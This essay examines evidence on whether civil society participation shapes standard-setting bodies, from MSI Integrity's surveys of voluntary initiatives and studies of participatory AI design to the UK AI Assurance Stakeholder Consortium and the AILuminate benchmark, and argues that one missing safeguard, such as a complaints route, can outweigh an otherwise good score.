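Even the share of comments that drafters accept can mislead, because it counts minor and major changes equally. Suppose rights groups send 300 comments and companies send 100. The drafters accept 60 from the rights groups (20 per cent) and ten from the companies (10 per cent). The rights groups' acceptance rate is twice as high, but if their 60 accepted comments only corrected definitions, and one of the companies' ten removed a compulsory test, the companies gained more.

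### A count of 45 initiatives

The broadest survey of who sits on these bodies is MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017). Its database covers 45 voluntary initiatives that set standards for companies or governments in more than one country, including several from earlier sections, such as the Forest Stewardship Council and EITI. Two researchers separately recorded the information on each initiative's website, and a third settled any differences. The team then showed its data to the initiatives, and ten replied with corrections or clarifications.

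| Feature | Initiatives that had it |
|---|---|
| Industry and civil society both on the main decision-making body | 43 of 44 (98%) |
| Affected people on that body | 6 of 44 (14%) |
| Equal numbers from industry and civil society | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| Checks on whether members comply | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Public reports of those checks | 15 of the 41 (37%) |
| Power to penalise members | 35 of 45 (78%) |
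| Any complaints process for communities or individuals | 40% |

The 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the database included only initiatives whose rules required more than one kind of stakeholder on their main body. This requirement excluded company-only schemes.

The low figure for affected people is more informative because many of the initiatives exist to protect them. They include workers, small farmers and communities near a mine. About half of the initiatives involved them in other ways, such as interviewing them during a compliance check, but those gave them no say in decisions.

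Civil society held the most seats on 18 boards, and industry held the most on 16. But industry's lead was sometimes larger. On three boards, including that of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, industry had at least four times as many seats as any other group, and none of the three had voting rules to correct the imbalance.

MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center stress that the database records whether a feature exists, not whether it works. An initiative with a complaints form that nobody answers would still count towards the 40 per cent. The figures are also about ten years old and rely on what initiatives chose to publish about themselves. They are most useful as a list of common gaps to check for in a new AI framework.

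### "Not fit-for-purpose"

In July 2020, the nonprofit MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a report on 40 initiatives. The report drew on ten years of work, in which the organisation interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, observed meetings, and hosted or joined almost 50 events. MSI Integrity also reviewed other research, asked experts to comment on its findings, and invited all 40 initiatives to check the material about them.

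MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives are "not fit-for-purpose to reliably detect abuses", hold companies to account or provide a remedy. It said this was because the initiatives work from the top down, without putting the people they are meant to protect at the centre, and because companies have kept their autonomy throughout. An initiative can therefore achieve little unless its corporate members are willing. In 2019, for example, Fairtrade International and Rainforest Alliance certified tea as slavery-free although it came from Sri Lankan plantations that paid workers as little as 14 US cents a day.

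MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives were useful for building trust, experimenting and learning. It wanted governments to treat an initiative's existence as a warning of a gap in the law, and to fill that gap with mandatory rules.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published a reply by Bennett Freeman in a blog series it ran with MSI Integrity, which had begun as a project of the clinic. Freeman had led the process that produced the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a code for oil and mining companies. He had also co-founded the Global Network Initiative and served on the boards of EITI and the Fair Labor Association. He therefore knew all four bodies firsthand and had his own record to defend.

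Freeman thought it premature to dismiss the initiatives. He argued that their founders had meant them to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act, and had seen them as a starting point for holding companies accountable. He accepted much of the criticism, including that the Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board and that the Voluntary Principles lacked transparency. He also conceded that it was "challenging to demonstrate direct positive impact", partly because it is hard to prove that an abuse would otherwise have happened.

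Freeman's strongest claim was that all four had "highly developed accountability mechanisms" that made companies demonstrate their efforts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 database, which recorded that the Voluntary Principles relied entirely on members' voluntary self-reporting. The rules may have improved by 2020, but his post gives no example of a company that changed its conduct because of them.

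MSI Integrity's method supports part of its verdict well, because an initiative's procedures can show what it is unable to do. For example, an injured worker can't get a remedy through an initiative that has no complaints process, and showing this doesn't require statistics. The tea case shows that serious abuse can occur despite certification.

Neither kind of evidence shows whether abuse is more or less common on certified plantations than on similar ones without a certificate. Researchers would have to compare the two, ideally after choosing at random which plantations joined, much as Duflo and colleagues randomly changed the rules for some auditors in Gujarat. The report gives good reason not to rely on such bodies to protect people, but without that comparison it can't show that they do no good.

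Freeman and MSI Integrity agree on more than the title *Not Fit-for-Purpose* suggests, since both want governments to regulate as well. They disagree about whether the voluntary bodies are worth repairing.

### Eighty participatory AI projects

A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI "initiatives" that mostly consulted people on narrow details. The figure almost certainly comes from Delgado, Madaio and colleagues' *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which analyses 80 research papers that describe designing an AI system with participants' help. They also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects.

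All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its outputs. Only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing what it should optimise, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders identified and chose the participants in 74 cases. The researchers went back to the same people more than once in just 18 projects.

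Most of the projects would be on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. The interviewees often regretted this and blamed deadlines, budgets and managers. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought two hours was better than nothing.

None of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI altogether. This is partly due to how the papers were chosen, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would be unlikely to produce a paper about designing an AI system. In other respects, the sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because people who publish papers on participation presumably care about it more than most developers do. The review covers the design of individual systems, so it is only indirect evidence about safety frameworks.

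It also can't show what happened after launch. The OECD post, which draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, reports that even highly participatory projects often hand control back to the builders at launch. This is one researcher's experience, but it suggests that anyone judging a framework should check a year after it takes effect whether the outsiders still have a part in it.

### What AI developers say they do

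Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared advice on involving stakeholders with practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, such as the OECD and Access Now, to find out why these organisations recommend it. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement as a way to share decision-making power more widely. Only 11 per cent of the people surveyed cited the similar aim of giving agency to those the system affects, while 58 per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 per cent wanted to make the product easier to use.

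The survey also shows who gets left out:

| Group | Respondents who said their system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't use the system but feel its effects | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Most outsiders joined late, to try a prototype or test the product's usability. None of the ten interviewees described working out a system's objectives with the people who would use it or be affected by it. Eight said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified a serious risk to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad publicity.

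Kallina and colleagues conclude that affected groups are rarely involved even when developers expect an impact on them. The percentages support this. The statistical tests add less support, because about 36 of the 130 respondents said their system affected the public and only about five had involved the public. With numbers that small, the tests could easily miss a real difference between systems that affect the public and systems that don't.

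Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the interviewees were mostly men in the UK. The results therefore don't describe the few companies that build the most advanced models. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who were already interested in it, so typical practice may be worse than what participants reported.

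Neither study of AI traced a demand to its outcome. The studies show that participants seldom had much chance to influence important decisions, but not how often those who had that chance changed one.

### The UK assurance consortium

In June 2026, the British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to help create a profession of people who check whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The public documents are good enough to try the procedure, but they give only a partial answer.

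In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute's discussion paper *Going pro?*, produced with the Center for Democracy & Technology, made seven policy recommendations for turning AI assurance into a profession. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute thought that relying on market incentives instead of regulation would require shared definitions and practices. A full assessment would follow each recommendation separately, but following the central idea of a profession is enough here.

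Two months later, DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which adopted that idea. DSIT promised a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. By the time the consortium launched, it had added two strands, on cross-border data standards and on expanding the profession in the UK and abroad, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. Both additions should help the industry grow, but no strand is devoted to the people whom badly checked systems might harm.

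According to the roadmap, the government chose to start with individual professionals because it decided the market wasn't mature enough for certifying the methods that assurance firms use or accrediting the firms themselves. Anyone can dispute that reason, so it meets the standard of the third step. The roadmap also puts the certification of AI products outside its scope, but doesn't explain why.

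No voting rule for the consortium has turned up, so it is unknown who could block its work. The government convened the consortium and decides what to do with that work.

The government would probably have backed an AI assurance profession without the institute's paper. The roadmap notes that BCS, a professional body, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and BCS said the plan reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. The government also had an economic reason to act, since the roadmap said the assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, could grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were addressed. The institute may have influenced the details, but the published texts don't show which ones.

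The institute has since become a core member, and the nine things that earlier sections found to matter look like this:

| Item | The UK consortium, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agenda | The government fixed the main tasks in 2025, before the consortium existed |
| Seats | The Ada Lovelace Institute has one of eight core places |
| Money | Unknown whether the institute gets paid for its time |
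| Text | Unknown, because no draft of the code or the skills framework has turned up |
| Vote | Unknown |
| Evidence | The consortium will map what assurance firms need to see. Access for civil society is unknown |
| Auditor | Unknown who will check that professionals follow the code |
| Publication | Unknown whether drafts, comments and minutes will be public |
| Complaint | Unknown whether a person harmed by a careless assessment can complain |

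The row on seats again shows how little we can learn from a headcount. The other core members are two professional bodies (BCS and the Chartered Quality Institute), three national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, and two independent experts. Civil society holds one place or three, depending on whether professional bodies count as part of it.

Industry has its own advisory group, led by techUK, so civil society may not be as far ahead of industry as it seems from the consortium's core places. No AI company or trade association holds one. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK promised that the voice of companies building, buying and deploying AI would be "embedded throughout the process". There is no known equivalent group for unions, consumers or civil rights organisations, although the consortium also has observers whom BCS doesn't name.

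Public descriptions of civil society's role have varied too. On the day the roadmap came out, BCS said the consortium would bring together professional bodies, civil society and industry. The roadmap named only professional bodies and organisations that deal with quality and standards. It also listed the meetings that had informed it, with industry, regulators, quality bodies and assurance providers, but described none of them as a meeting with civil society.

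The many unknowns don't mean that the consortium has failed. Its initial one-year term runs until June 2027, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In December 2026, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described the consortium's work on the profession as under way.

Once the skills framework is published, someone judging whether participation made a difference could start by checking how it treats one finding cited in the roadmap. Research for the government found that AI auditors must be able to evaluate the wider effects of systems on society, as well as whether they meet technical requirements. If the framework makes this a required skill, an auditor who lacks it shouldn't qualify. If the framework only includes it as an optional course, the finding will have lost most of its effect, even though the framework still mentions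 it.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI, also publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades chatbots on their answers to prompts that invite harmful replies. Civil society's influence on the benchmark is unconfirmed for all nine items in the table, so a score would be a guess, though the procedure still shows where to look for evidence.

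The most important text in a benchmark is the test itself. If a disability group asks for tests of abuse aimed at disabled people, MLCommons could agree and add a line to its definition of hate speech. Anyone assessing whether the request made a difference would still need to know how many prompts deal with such abuse and how much they count towards the grade, because two prompts among thousands would have almost no effect on the result.

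Benchmarks also need to keep some prompts secret, because otherwise developers could train their models to pass. But this secrecy prevents the disability group from checking whether it got what it asked for. MLCommons could publish the number of prompts on each subject and let a reviewer the group trusts read the secret ones.

Who could block a change is especially important here, because a company whose chatbot is graded has an interest in where the pass mark is set. Anyone assessing participation should find out whether such companies vote on the pass mark, and whether an outsider can challenge a grade that seems too generous.

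### When one gap outweighs the rest

A framework protects people only if several stages succeed in turn. If we mark each of the nine items and add up the marks, the total can be high even if one of those stages fails. The following figures are invented. Each percentage is the chance that a stage succeeds if the earlier ones have.

| Stage | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the harm | 90% | 60% |
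| An auditor finds the breach | 90% | 60% |
| Someone outside the company learns of it | 5% | 60% |
| That person can get the company to fix it | 90% | 60% |
| **Average** | **69%** | **60%** |
| **Chance that all four happen** | **3.6%** | **13%** |

Framework A could satisfy eight of the nine items, including civil society seats, generous funding, a fair vote, an independent auditor and a complaints procedure, and lack only a duty to publish findings. It would have a better average than framework B, which is mediocre on all nine, but B would get more than three times as many breaches fixed through outside pressure.

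Greenpeace had votes in the Forest Stewardship Council but no audit reports, a situation rather like framework A. The Do Not Track talks lacked any way to make advertisers comply.

Something outside the framework can sometimes fill a gap. A leak can reveal information that a consortium didn't publish, and a court can hear a case that the consortium has no procedure for. Before treating a missing item as decisive, an assessor should therefore check whether anything else serves the same purpose for the people affected. But a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that an AI system was involved is unlikely to get help from a leak or a court.

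In the British case, the ability to file complaints could be the deciding factor. The Ada Lovelace Institute may help write an excellent code of ethics, but if nobody outside the profession can report a member who breaks it, the register will mostly be a list of people who have promised to follow it. Before the consortium's first year ends, the institute could ask for a complaints route and for published drafts with reasons for each major change.
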